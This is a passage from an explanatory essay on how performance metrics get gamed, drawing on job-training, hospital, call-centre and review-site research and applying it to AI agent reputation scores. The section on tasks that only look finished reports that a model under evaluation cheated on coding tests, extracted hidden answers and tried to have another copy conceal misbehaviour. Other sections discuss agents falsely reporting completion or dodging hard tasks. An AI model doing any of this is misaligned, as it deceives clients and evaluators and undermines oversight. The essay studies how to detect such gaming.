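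The government tried to prevent this by adjusting each agency's target. An agency that enrolled more high-school dropouts, for instance, had to place a smaller share of its trainees in jobs. In 1993 the adjusted employment targets ranged from 37 to 74 percent.

In *Curbing cream-skimming*, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) tested whether the adjustments worked. The government revised the allowance for each group every two years, and they studied three of these changes between 1993 and 1998. When the allowance for a group rose, agencies enrolled more people from it. This reduced selection between groups, but selection within groups remained. The additional recruits did worse on the performance measure than the group members agencies were already enrolling, which suggests that caseworkers could tell who was likely to do well and had been taking the best prospects in each group first.

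Courty and colleagues suggest that this may also explain why earlier studies found mixed evidence of selection. If the adjustment removed much of the incentive, weak selection doesn't show that agencies ignored their scores.

Some caseworkers resisted the incentive. Courty and colleagues cite research by Heckman, Smith and Taber, who found that staff at one stage preferred applicants with the worst job prospects and attributed this to a "social worker mentality". An AI agent trained on its completion rate has no obvious equivalent unless its developer supplies one.

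The damage also depends on how much easy and hard cases each gain from the service. In an earlier paper, also called *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that agencies responded to the standards but that their selection of participants made little difference to the program's efficiency. If easy and hard cases benefit about equally from training, choosing the easy ones is unfair but not very wasteful. In the invented example, hard tasks are worth more per hour, so the waste is large. A designer has to know which situation applies before spending much on prevention.

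### Tasks that only look finished

AI agents have made false completion easy to observe. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, an article on the news site Transformer.

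The model often cheated, by which METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some cases, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

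METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs give results that differ by a factor of more than 20, and METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. The lowest may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest credits the model with work it never did. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. An evaluator who drops doubtful cases can therefore lose data on hard tasks, as a platform can when its agents refuse them.

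The choice is easier for a reputation score. A client who asked for working software and got a program that only passes the tests hasn't received the work, so the task should count as a failure.

Sometimes the platform's own rule creates the false completion. Suppose a company's support agent marks a case as resolved whenever the customer doesn't write again within a day. Out of 100 customers, 60 get an answer that works, 25 give up and 15 write back. The agent's completion rate is 85 percent, though it helped only 60 people. It could raise the rate further by being so unhelpful that the other 15 give up too. To find out how many customers the agent helped, the company has to ask some of those who didn't write back.

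False reporting can harm an organization's work as well as make its records inaccurate. In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke studied a large government organization whose staff reported outcomes strategically to get bigger awards. They asked whether this affected only the accounting or also took time and resources away from productive work, and found that it harmed the organization's real goal.

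### Log offers and refusals

A platform that records only accepted tasks can't detect refusals. It needs to log every offer, with the task's type and difficulty, the agent's answer and what happened to the task afterwards. If an agent lets an offer expire, or accepts a task and hands it back within minutes, the platform should count this as a refusal.

It is useful to compare acceptance rates over time and between groups, as in the surgery studies. Suppose an agent accepted 90 percent of easy offers and 80 percent of hard ones before completion rates affected who got work. Afterwards it still accepts 90 percent of easy offers but only 40 percent of hard ones. If agents on a part of the platform where the score has no effect show no such change, the score is the likely cause.

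If a platform counted every refusal as a failure, an agent would gain by accepting any task it had even a slight chance of finishing, including hard tasks in the example where its chance is below 49 percent. Clients would then wait for work that a better agent could have done. A platform should let agents refuse tasks and check whether their refusals do harm.

A platform can check whether refusals help or hurt clients by following the refused tasks. If another agent soon takes them and usually finishes them, refusing probably improved the match. If the tasks wait for days or go to agents who fail, the refusals are hurting clients. Dranove and colleagues could judge the report cards because they had outcomes for heart attack patients whether or not a surgeon operated. They suggest that report cards should cover everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had a particular operation. A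 platform can do the same by reporting the share of all hard tasks that get done, including refused ones, alongside each agent's completion rate.

The log fails to show when agents avoid hard tasks before anyone offers them. A developer can leave difficult work out of the agent's advertised skills, and an agent can quote a price for it that no client will pay. An agent may also get few hard tasks through no choice of its own. Heckman and colleagues report that participation in the job-training program depended on eligibility rules, people's own decisions and what they knew about the program, as well as the agencies' choices. So an agent's mix of tasks isn't enough to show that it chose easy ones.

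### Adjust for difficulty

For a mixture of tasks, the adjustment divides the number an agent finished by the number other agents would finish on average. If the hypothetical agent takes 20 easy and 20 hard tasks, it finishes an average of 19.6 easy and 16 hard ones, or 35.6 in total. Other agents would finish 19 easy and 14 hard ones, or 33 in total, so the ratio is 35.6/33, or about 1.08.

This ratio measures an agent's skill relative to other agents, not the value of its work. If other agents also finished 80 percent of hard tasks, the agent's ratio would be 1.00 for hard work and 1.03 for easy work, so it would again have a reason to take only easy tasks. Yet hard tasks would still produce more value, 160 compared with 98 for easy ones. A platform that wants more hard work done has to reward it separately, for instance through pay.

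Agents can also still choose the easier tasks within a category, as the job-training agencies did. An agent that can tell which hard tasks have an 85 percent chance of success and which have 50 percent will take the former, and the platform will compare it with agents that took both. If every agent refuses the hardest tasks in the category, the expected completion rate rises, and a newcomer that accepts everything looks incompetent. Finer categories reduce the problem but leave fewer tasks in each, so luck has more influence on the score.

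Agents can also game the difficulty ratings. Suppose the agent that takes only easy tasks rates them itself and labels 38 of its 100 tasks as hard. Other agents' expected total falls from 95 to 62 × 0.95 + 38 × 0.70 = 85.5, and the ratio rises to 98/85.5, or 1.15, slightly above the score of an agent that really did only hard tasks.

Vallance and colleagues show how to check for this. The English risk adjustment used nine patient characteristics, and they considered only one subjective, a grade for the patient's general fitness before surgery. Surgeons could have gained by having patients recorded as less fit than they were, or by having planned operations recorded as urgent, since the published score excluded urgent cases. The researchers compared the fitness grades and the share of urgent operations before and after publication. The spread of grades hardly changed, and the urgent share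 went from 15.5 to 15.6 percent.

The English system left little room for manipulation. Audit staff entered the clinical data from patients' records, surgeons could not edit that data, and the national statistics office supplied the data on deaths. A platform can copy this by fixing each task's difficulty rating before offering the task to anyone, and by basing the rating on facts such as how long similar tasks took.

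Keeping a separate score for each kind of work avoids part of the problem. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that do software work. In its example, two agents compete for a security audit. One has a 92 percent success rate over 500 debugging tasks, and the other has an 85 percent success rate over only 30 audits. A single score would probably favor the debugger. Under the proposed scheme, the debugging record doesn't count, and the auditor's record gets extra weight because human experts checked it, while automated tests checked the debugger's work. Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the scheme, and it doesn't stop an agent from choosing the easiest audits.

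Separate scores may also spread work more widely. Chiu and colleagues simulated a job market in which each agent has a reputation for each type of task. When they raised the number of task types from 1 to 64, inequality between agents fell from 0.70 to 0.24 on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1.

### Assign some tasks at random

An agent can't select tasks that a platform assigns by lottery. If the agent finishes 80 percent of the hard tasks it chose but 60 percent of the hard tasks it was assigned at random, choice accounts for about 20 points of the higher rate. Other agents' results on randomly assigned hard tasks give an expected rate that selection hasn't inflated.

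The platform has to count every assigned task, including any the agent refuses. Otherwise the agent can refuse the worst ones and again choose which tasks affect its score. The random tasks must also count as much toward the score as the others, or the agent may put little effort into them.

The test's main limitation is the amount of randomly assigned work it requires. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap between rates of 80 and 60 percent, a platform needs about 80 hard tasks in each group. At four hours a task, that is 320 hours of randomly assigned work for one agent. Pooling 20 agents reduces this to four random tasks each, which is enough to show that some agents on the platform are selecting their tasks, but not to identify them.

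The lottery also disadvantages some clients, who get an agent that would rightly have declined the task. It should therefore include only agents that claim they can do the work, and exclude tasks where failure would be dangerous, such as heart surgery.

Randomizing can also show whether finishing a task helps the client. A randomized evaluation of the job-training program let researchers estimate what training added compared with no training. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith found that the short-term measures in the standards were only weakly, and sometimes inversely, related to the long-term effects. An agency could have met its targets honestly, with no selection, and still have helped its trainees very little.

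### Recheck a sample of finished work

None of these comparisons detects an agent that falsely reports success, and difficulty adjustment increases how much a false report raises the agent's score. In the invented example, one false completion among 25 hard tasks adds 0.057 to the agent's ratio, compared with 0.011 for one among 100 easy tasks. So a platform also has to reopen some tasks reported as finished and check whether the work was done. It should choose these tasks at random after the agent has submitted the work, and check a larger share of the hard ones.

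If 5 out of 50 rechecked tasks turn out to be unfinished, a reported completion rate of 98 percent falls to about 88 percent. But the true share of false completions could be from about 3 to 22 percent. Even if all 50 pass, the share could be as high as 6 percent.

The penalty for a false completion matters as much as the share of tasks checked. Suppose a platform rechecks 5 percent of finished tasks and treats each false completion it finds as an ordinary failure. An agent that admits a failure gets no credit, while one that lies gets credit 95 percent of the time and otherwise scores the same as if it had admitted the failure. If a success earns one point, the platform has to deduct more than 19 points for each lie it catches to make admitting failure the better choice on average.

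Rechecks can also show whether the completion rate has become a worse guide to the value of finished work since the platform began rewarding it. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke compare the correlation between a performance measure and an organization's true goal before and after the organization starts rewarding the measure. They infer gaming if the correlation falls, and data from a public-sector organization fit this pattern. A platform can run the same test using the rechecked value of finished work in place of the true goal, provided it began rechecking work before it began rewarding completion.

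A recheck that runs the same tests the agent has already learned to pass will miss the same bad work. Independent checks on the agent's claims help, but the agent may adapt to those too. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the environment METR was testing it in, and OpenAI reported incidents where the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehavior was so easy to see, but wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to evade detection.

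A platform that starts rechecking and then finds fewer false completions can't tell from the drop alone whether its agents have become more honest or better at hiding false completions. It can find out by having a human expert review a few of the tasks that passed the recheck, without telling the agents which ones.

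## Testing a response-time score for hasty and empty replies

"Response time" can mean at least three things. Suppose a client writes at 9:00 and an automatic message acknowledges the request at 9:01. The agent starts work at 9:05 and sends an answer at 9:20, and the client confirms at 9:40 that it worked. The time to first reply is 1 minute. The time per case, which counts only the agent's own working time, is 15 minutes. The time to solution is 40 minutes.

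| Metric | What it leaves out | Shortcuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first reply | Whether the reply helps | Send an empty acknowledgment or a hasty guess, or hold messages somewhere until the clock has to start |
| Time per case | What happens after the agent stops working | Give a short answer, or transfer the client to someone else |
| Time to solution | Whether the client agrees that the problem is solved | Close the case early and treat the client's next message as a new case |

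An empty acknowledgment does clients little direct harm, and less than a hasty answer does. The client in the example still gets an answer at 9:20, and may be glad to know that the message arrived. But empty acknowledgments make the metric useless for choosing agents, because an agent that never follows up also scores 1 minute.

### When a faster reply delays the solution

In an invented example, an agent can reply in two ways. A careful reply takes 20 minutes and solves 90 percent of cases. A hasty reply takes 4 minutes and solves 40 percent. A client whose problem isn't solved takes 30 minutes to try the advice, notice that it failed and write again.

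Let r be the time a reply takes, p its chance of solving the case and d the delay before an unsatisfied client returns. If every later reply has the same chance of success, the mean time to solution T satisfies T = r + (1 − p)(d + T), which gives

T = (r + (1 − p)d) / p

For careful replies, this is (20 + 3)/0.9, or about 26 minutes. For hasty replies, it is (4 + 18)/0.4, or 55 minutes.

| | Careful | Hasty |
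| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first reply | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Mean time to solution | 26 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Replies per client | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Agent's working time per client | 22 minutes | 10 minutes |

Switching to hasty replies cuts the agent's time to first reply by 80 percent but more than doubles the time clients wait for a solution. The real delay may be longer, since the cases that remain after a failed hasty reply are probably harder than average. If the agent instead followed a failed hasty reply with a careful one, the mean wait for a solution would be 4 + 0.6 × (30 + 25.6), or about 37 minutes, which is still worse than starting with a careful reply.

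Haste isn't always a distortion, though. Hasty replies solve problems sooner if clients return in less than 8.8 minutes, the point at which the two values of T are equal. An AI client that can test an answer in seconds might sensibly prefer several quick attempts. Hasty replies may also get people served sooner when the workload is heavy. The careful agent can handle at most 2.7 new clients an hour, and the hasty one can handle 6, so if four clients arrive every hour, the careful agent's queue grows all day.

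Scoring time to solution instead of response time can still favor hasty replies when clients give up. Suppose half of the clients with an unsolved problem never write again. Hasty replies then solve only 57 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for careful ones. But the mean time to solution among solved cases is about 19 minutes for hasty replies and 23 for careful ones. The hasty agent looks faster because the clients who would have waited longest have left. A platform therefore has to report the share of clients helped alongside any average time.

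### England's four-hour target

England's emergency departments provide the best evidence on what happens when missing a time limit has serious consequences. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. The government later lowered the target to 95 percent. Managers could lose their jobs for poor compliance. The clock stopped when a patient left the department, even if treatment continued elsewhere in the hospital.

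The recorded share of patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using these departments. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report these figures but doubt how much of the improvement was real. Besides the cancelled operations and ambulance queues described earlier, they list hospitals that brought in extra staff while the government was measuring them. They also cite a study that found a peak in the distribution of waits at four hours. Such a peak, where unusually many cases fall just inside a limit, is called *bunching*.

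Ambulance services, which had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, had a sharper peak. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Bevan and Hood's example shows a spike at eight minutes, which strongly implies that someone had reclassified responses that took between eight and nine minutes. The services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10 percent of emergency calls in that category, and others more than 50 percent.

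The worst harm came from a target that covered only first appointments. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. According to incident records, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Time to first reply creates the same incentive, because an agent can raise its score by answering new clients before those who have already written once.

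Patients' reports suggest that some of the improvement in emergency departments was real. In the survey mentioned earlier, 69 percent of patients said they had spent less than four hours there. Two years later the share had risen to 77 percent, though the official figure had reached 96 percent by then.

The target also appears to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) used the bunching to estimate the target's effects. The general method is to fit a smooth curve to the waits far from the limit, treat it as the distribution that would have occurred without a target, and compare it with the actual one. The paper found that the target shortened stays by 21 minutes for the patients it affected. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, which looks like distortion, but mortality fell by 14 percent.

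Gruber and colleagues attribute the lower mortality to the shorter waits, after examining how ill the patients were and how crowded the hospitals were. In a summary for VoxEU, they add that mortality fell most in the groups whose waits fell most, and that extra admissions showed no such pattern. They caution that this comparison between groups isn't causal, so the evidence that the target reduced deaths is stronger than the evidence that shorter waits were the reason.

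Later work supports the idea that long waits are dangerous. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk* reports on a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. When England's health service planned to abolish the target, Black (2022) argued against the plan on similar grounds in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*.

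Results from other countries are less clear. Australian hospitals became less crowded under a four-hour rule, but Open Forum reports that its effect on deaths within 30 days remained unsettled. In New Zealand, which had a less strict target, admission rates hardly changed and fewer patients left before their care was complete, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand. Hospitals there moved patients to other departments faster and invested in new facilities and short-stay observation units. A short-stay unit can improve care, but it may also help a hospital meet the target by moving a patient to a different room.

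The English target therefore distorted care but probably still helped patients, because waiting in an emergency department is itself harmful. In most reputation systems, a slow reply does less harm than a wrong one, so a time limit may not bring the same benefit.

### Call centers and Stack Overflow

Call centers have long scored staff on average handling time, which includes the length of the call, so agents can improve their scores by hanging up early. Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, noticed a surprising number of calls under ten seconds in the records of an Israeli bank. Some agents were hanging up on customers to get extra rest. The researchers note that this also happens elsewhere, often because managers put too much emphasis on short calls or on the number of calls each agent handles. The gaming in this case showed up as a cluster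 of calls near zero, far from any limit, so a platform should look at the whole distribution of times.

A reputation system can reward speed without measuring it. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, users earn reputation points when others vote for their answers. An early answer is visible for longer and can collect votes before a more thorough one appears. Users called this the "fastest gun in the West" problem, and some responded by posting a few lines at once and filling in the rest later. This does readers little harm if the author finishes the answer. An early answer that leads in votes is also not necessarily worse than later ones, because experts may need less time to write a good answer.

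### Buying agents that take the first offer

AI agents that shop for people may reward speed even more. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models acted for both customers and businesses. The main experiments used up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either restaurants or home-improvement contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one.

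Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that lacked any of these was worth nothing to the customer. A complete purchase was worth twice the average price of the items, minus what the customer paid. The researchers told each buying agent to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price.

The buying agents overwhelmingly took the first offer they received. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a post about the project, gives these shares:

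| Buying agent's model | First offer | Second offer | Third offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues found the weakest preference for first offers in GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. It took the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5. That is below the 10- to 30-fold range they use to describe the overall advantage for businesses that respond first.

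These numbers probably rest on only about 15 purchases per model, since all of the shares are multiples of one fifteenth. If so, GPT-4.1 took the first offer nine times, and an agent choosing at random among three offers would have about a 3 percent chance of taking the first one nine or more times. The exact ratios therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the direction is the same in every model that completed purchases.

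It is also unclear how much the preference harmed customers. Bansal and colleagues conclude that speed matters more than quality. But they used three identical businesses in the related test of whether agents favor businesses listed first, and they don't describe a different set for the test of offer order. If the offers were identical too, taking the first one was harmless, and the result shows only that agents favor speed when offers are equally good.

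In another experiment by Bansal and colleagues, total customer benefit fell from about 1,800 to 600 when Claude Sonnet 4 received up to 100 search results instead of 3. They suspect that accepting early offers contributed to the drop, but the model also contacted many unsuitable businesses and had to process much more text.

No later study seems to have repeated the test of offer order. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) comes closest. It tested 28 language models on 3,600 hotel bookings, each presented twice with the order of the options reversed. Five small models chose the first hotel in 88 to 100 percent of cases, whatever its price or quality. The other 23 responded to the hotels' features, though one still picked the earlier option about 81 percent of the time. Kireyev's models saw all the options at once, whereas Microsoft's buying agents received offers one after another and could pay before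 the rest arrived.

The difference suggests that a platform could fix the problem by collecting offers for a fixed period and then showing them together in random order, so that a business gains nothing by replying in one second instead of thirty. The platform should run the test with the models its clients use, since both studies included models that are now old.

A client's instructions can also make speed matter more. In an experiment with sellers on Amazon, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that a model told to value delivery time chose the faster seller 69.3 percent of the time, up from 53.9 percent, and gave less weight to price. The experiment tested delivery speed, but a buying agent told to value quick replies might also give more weight to speed and less to price.

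### Ratings that reward longer answers

Scoring an agent on response time favors short replies, whereas scoring it on people's ratings has often favored long ones. In the standard method of training language models on human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model rates highly. Raters tend to favor longer answers, perhaps because they seem more thorough, so the trained models began to write more.

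Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested how much of the apparent improvement from preference training came from longer answers. They trained models with a reward that depended only on the answer's length, which reproduced most of preference training's gain over the starting model. Because the raters' judgments and the preference models both favored longer answers, the gain didn't show that the answers were more useful.

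Developers have since tried to correct for length in both testing and training. A 2024 version of AlpacaEval, an automatic test that compares models' answers, estimates which answer would win if both were equally long. Developers have also penalized length directly in training models that reason at length before answering. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its Kimi k1.5 model describes a reward that compares several answers to the same problem. A correct answer earns more if it is shorter than the others. A wrong answer can lose points for being long but never gains any for being short.

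This last condition also matters for response time. If a platform gave a speed bonus only when a reply solved the problem, an agent would gain nothing from a fast, empty message. It could still gain by rushing, because a hasty reply that happened to work would earn the bonus. In the invented example, a hasty agent would earn it on 40 percent of its first replies. To prevent this, the platform has to make the penalty for a failed reply larger than the bonus, or measure the time until the problem is solved.

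### Time the client's problem, not the agent's reply

The most useful single test compares the agent's response time with the client's time to solution. A platform should start the clock when the client sends the first message and keep it running through transfers and reopened cases. Otherwise an agent could hold messages in an untimed queue, as English hospitals held patients in ambulances. If first replies get faster after the platform starts rewarding speed but solutions take longer, agents are probably rushing.

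To measure time to solution, the platform has to recognize when several messages concern the same problem. Otherwise an agent that closes cases early gets credit for several quick solutions to a problem it never solved. The platform can group a client's messages on one subject within, say, two weeks, including any sent to a different agent. It also has to survey a sample of silent clients, as in the earlier example of the support agent.

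Reopened cases and follow-ups per case give an earlier warning. In the example, clients average 0.11 follow-ups after careful replies and 1.5 after hasty ones, so a few dozen cases would reveal the difference. Real changes are likely to be smaller. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of reopened cases from 10 to 15 percent, a platform needs nearly 700 cases from before the rise and as many from after it.

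A client may follow up to say thank you or ask about something new, so a follow-up isn't always a sign of failure. An agent can also reduce follow-ups by discouraging them, for instance by replying from an address that doesn't accept messages. Reading a random sample of follow-ups shows how often clients are repeating their original question. Follow-up rates, like completion rates, should be compared between cases of similar difficulty.

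If the score includes a time limit, the platform should look for bunching as well. Suppose an agent gets credit for closing a case within 60 minutes, and the smooth pattern of its other times predicts the middle column here:

| Time to close | Cases expected | Cases observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 55 to 60 minutes | 36 | 79 |
| 60 to 65 minutes | 32 | 6 |
| 65 to 70 minutes | 28 | 14 |
| 70 to 75 minutes | 25 | 22 |

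There are 43 more cases than expected just under the limit and 43 fewer above it. The agent is clearly responding to the limit, but the table would look the same whether it was working faster, closing cases prematurely or altering the recorded times.

The platform can use other data to tell these explanations apart. If the agent is closing cases prematurely, clients should reopen more of the cases that ended between 55 and 60 minutes than of those that ended a little earlier. If the agent is altering times, its records won't match the times at which clients sent and received messages. If neither sign appears, the agent may have done what the platform wanted. Bunching can also hide a slowdown, in which an agent takes closer to 60 minutes on easy cases it used to finish in 40 because nothing rewards finishing sooner.

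A score based on an average sets no time limit, so cases won't cluster just below one. The platform can instead look for very short times, like the calls of under ten seconds at the Israeli bank, and read some of those replies to check whether they contain an answer.

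## Testing a review count for selective requests and false reviews

An agent can raise its review count by asking clients for reviews, and it can choose whom to ask. In an invented example, an agent has worked for 100 clients, of whom 70 are satisfied and 30 are not. If nobody asks for reviews, 10 percent of each group writes one. If the agent asks only the satisfied clients, half of them write one, and so do 10 percent of the dissatisfied clients, as before. If the platform asks everyone, half of each group writes one.

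| | Nobody asks | Agent asks satisfied clients | Platform asks everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive reviews | 7 | 35 | 35 |
| Negative reviews | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Review count | 10 | 38 | 50 |
| Positive share | 70% | 92% | 70% |
| Positive reviews per job | 7% | 35% | 35% |

Selective requests nearly quadruple the review count and raise the share of positive reviews from 70 to 92 percent, though the work is the same and every review is honest.

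If the score depended only on the review count, the agent would do best to ask everyone, which brings in 50 reviews. Asking selectively helps only because the score also depends on how positive the reviews are, or because the client reading it considers that too. A platform that wants to show experience could avoid the problem by displaying the number of completed jobs instead, which doesn't depend on who writes reviews.

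### Positive reviews per transaction

In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis (2015) proposed a measure that accounts for clients who write nothing. On eBay, the usual measure, the positive share of all feedback, had become almost useless for telling sellers apart because it averaged more than 99 percent and the median seller had a perfect record. Nosko and Tadelis argued that many unhappy buyers kept quiet because complaining was unpleasant and could provoke the seller. They therefore divided each seller's positive reviews by all their transactions, including those without feedback. This measure averaged about 64 percent and varied much more between sellers.

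They then tested the new measure in an experiment on eBay's search results. For a randomly chosen group of buyers, eBay ranked sellers who scored well on the measure higher. These buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again than buyers who saw the ordinary ranking, which is good evidence that silence contained information about quality. But eBay didn't display the measure, so sellers had no reason to try to raise it.

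The measure lowers an agent's score when clients leave no review, which is appropriate on a site where silence often means dissatisfaction. Suppose two agents each have 7 positive and 3 negative reviews, one after 20 jobs and the other after 100. Both have a positive share of 70 percent, but the first gets 35 percent on the new measure and the second gets 7 percent. In the invented example, satisfied and dissatisfied clients are equally likely to stay silent, so a client's silence is not evidence either way. The measure still ranks agents correctly if they all get reviews at the same rate. An agent with 90 satisfied clients would get 9 percent, compared with 7 percent for an agent with 70.

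Once agents know about the measure, they can raise their scores by asking clients for reviews. Selective requests lift the agent in the example from 7 to 35 percent. Asking everyone also gives 35 percent, because a negative review and no review count the same. An agent that asks its satisfied clients and gets reviews from half of them needs only 15 satisfied clients out of 100 to overtake an agent that satisfies 70 and asks nobody.

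Subtracting negative reviews would make this worse. Positive minus negative reviews would equal 32 percent of jobs for an agent that asks selectively and only 20 percent for one that asks everyone, so seeking honest criticism would lower an agent's score. The measure works better if the platform sends all the requests itself, with the same wording and at the same interval after each job. The agent then has less influence over the response rate, though it can still privately encourage its happiest clients to reply.

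### What happens when everyone gets a request

Asking everyone for a review produces an accurate score only if satisfied and dissatisfied clients respond at the same rate. In the example they do, so asking everyone restores the true share of 70 percent. If only a fifth of the dissatisfied clients responded, they would write 6 negative reviews and the positive share would be 85 percent.

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses data from a hotel group that surveyed its guests privately about their satisfaction and asked a random fraction of respondents to write a public review. The data are unusually good because they include private ratings from guests who never posted a review, which Karaman could compare with the public reviews.

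Without a request, guests with extreme experiences were the most likely to write reviews, and very dissatisfied guests wrote them more often than very satisfied ones. Requests made every group more likely to write, but had the largest effect on guests with moderate experiences. With requests, the spread of public ratings was closer to the spread of private ratings.

The average rating didn't become more accurate, however, because requested reviews overstated guests' average satisfaction as much as unrequested ones did. One possible reason is that moderately satisfied guests, whose ratings would have lowered the average, remained underrepresented. The private ratings came only from guests who took the survey, so they are an imperfect record of what all guests thought.

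Requests can also move criticism to where fewer people see it. The hotel group started with a random subset of its hotels when it began asking guests for reviews on its own website, and Karaman found that these requests reduced the number of one-star reviews on TripAdvisor, an independent travel site. A business could thus improve its public record by asking every client to post a review on a less widely read site. A platform that imports ratings from elsewhere should find out where else the agent's clients can complain.

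Selective requests are a problem on TripAdvisor too. The site offers hotels a service that emails guests to ask for reviews, and the company says hotels that use it get 28 percent more reviews on average. Karaman chose not to use data from this service because, according to a newspaper report, some hotels asked only the guests they expected to praise them for reviews.

*Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems* suggests that retailers send review requests to a random sample of buyers and hide existing reviews while people write. Data from four online retailers showed that such requests reduced bias. Karaman found that guests who saw earlier reviews adjusted their own ratings toward the existing average, which offset some of the extreme ratings and made the overall distribution more representative. This seems to count against hiding reviews, but if an agent has already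 inflated its average through selective requests, new reviewers who adjust toward that average will help preserve the error. Hiding earlier reviews is therefore safer on a platform where agents have a reason to manipulate them.

A review count also gives every review the same weight, although a new client usually learns more from an agent's fifth review than from its five-hundredth. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026) point out in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter* that businesses target review requests at past buyers, while future buyers get the benefit.

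### How to detect selective requests

If review requests go through the platform, the platform can compare the clients an agent asked with those it didn't. Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 jobs ended in a refund or a reopened case. The agent asked 67 of the 80 clients whose jobs went smoothly (84 percent), but only 3 of the other 20 (15 percent). That gap is strong evidence of selection, and the platform can find it without knowing what any client thought.

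An agent can also ask for reviews by email or in conversation, where the platform keeps no record. A rise in positive reviews from 7 to 35, while negative ones stay at 3, is then a clue, but a weak one for a single agent. With only 10 reviews from before the change, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The platform can look for the same pattern across many agents to find out how common the practice is, but shouldn't punish one agent on this evidence.

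A private survey of randomly chosen clients is more reliable. Suppose the platform surveys 50 of the agent's clients, 40 answer and 28 of those are satisfied. Even if the 10 who didn't answer were also satisfied, the share would be 76 percent. Allowing for the sample size, the share among all the agent's clients would probably be no higher than about 86 percent. The public figure of 92 percent is therefore too high. The survey doesn't show why, since dissatisfied clients may not have posted reviews even if the agent did nothing to influence them.

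### Ratings that rise by themselves

Positive shares can also increase because clients become more lenient. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers rose substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain this, so they compared ratings with review text in one of the marketplaces. If buyers describe their experience in the same terms as before but give more stars, their standards have probably fallen. Using this method, they attributed much of the increase to lower standards.

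Filippas and colleagues argue that buyers inflate ratings because they don't want to harm the person they are rating. When most sellers have nearly perfect ratings, a middling rating damages a seller, so buyers feel pressure to give a higher one. This raises the average further and makes an honest middling rating even more harmful.

In the invented example, suppose the platform asks every client for a review, but 5 of the 15 dissatisfied reviewers click "positive" to spare the agent. The positive share rises from 70 to 80 percent without any selective request. If the platform gives more work to agents with higher scores, a negative rating harms the agent more, and clients may become more reluctant to leave one. A private question that doesn't affect the agent's score reduces this pressure. The platform can ask a sample of clients this question every year and compare their answers with the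 public ratings. If the public ratings rise and the private answers don't, the public ratings have inflated.

### Bought reviews

An agent that pays for praise can get a high rating even if few clients are satisfied. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, 2022) examines how sellers do this on Amazon. Sellers recruited buyers in private Facebook groups and refunded them after they ordered the product and left a five-star review. The researchers collected data on these offers and tracked the products' reviews and sales.

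Buying reviews was associated with a significant but short-lived rise in a product's rating and number of reviews. When sellers stopped, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. He and colleagues interpret this as a sign that sellers buy reviews mostly for low-quality products, rather than as a form of advertising to help good new products get their first customers. They also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that buying reviews had a large effect on sales.

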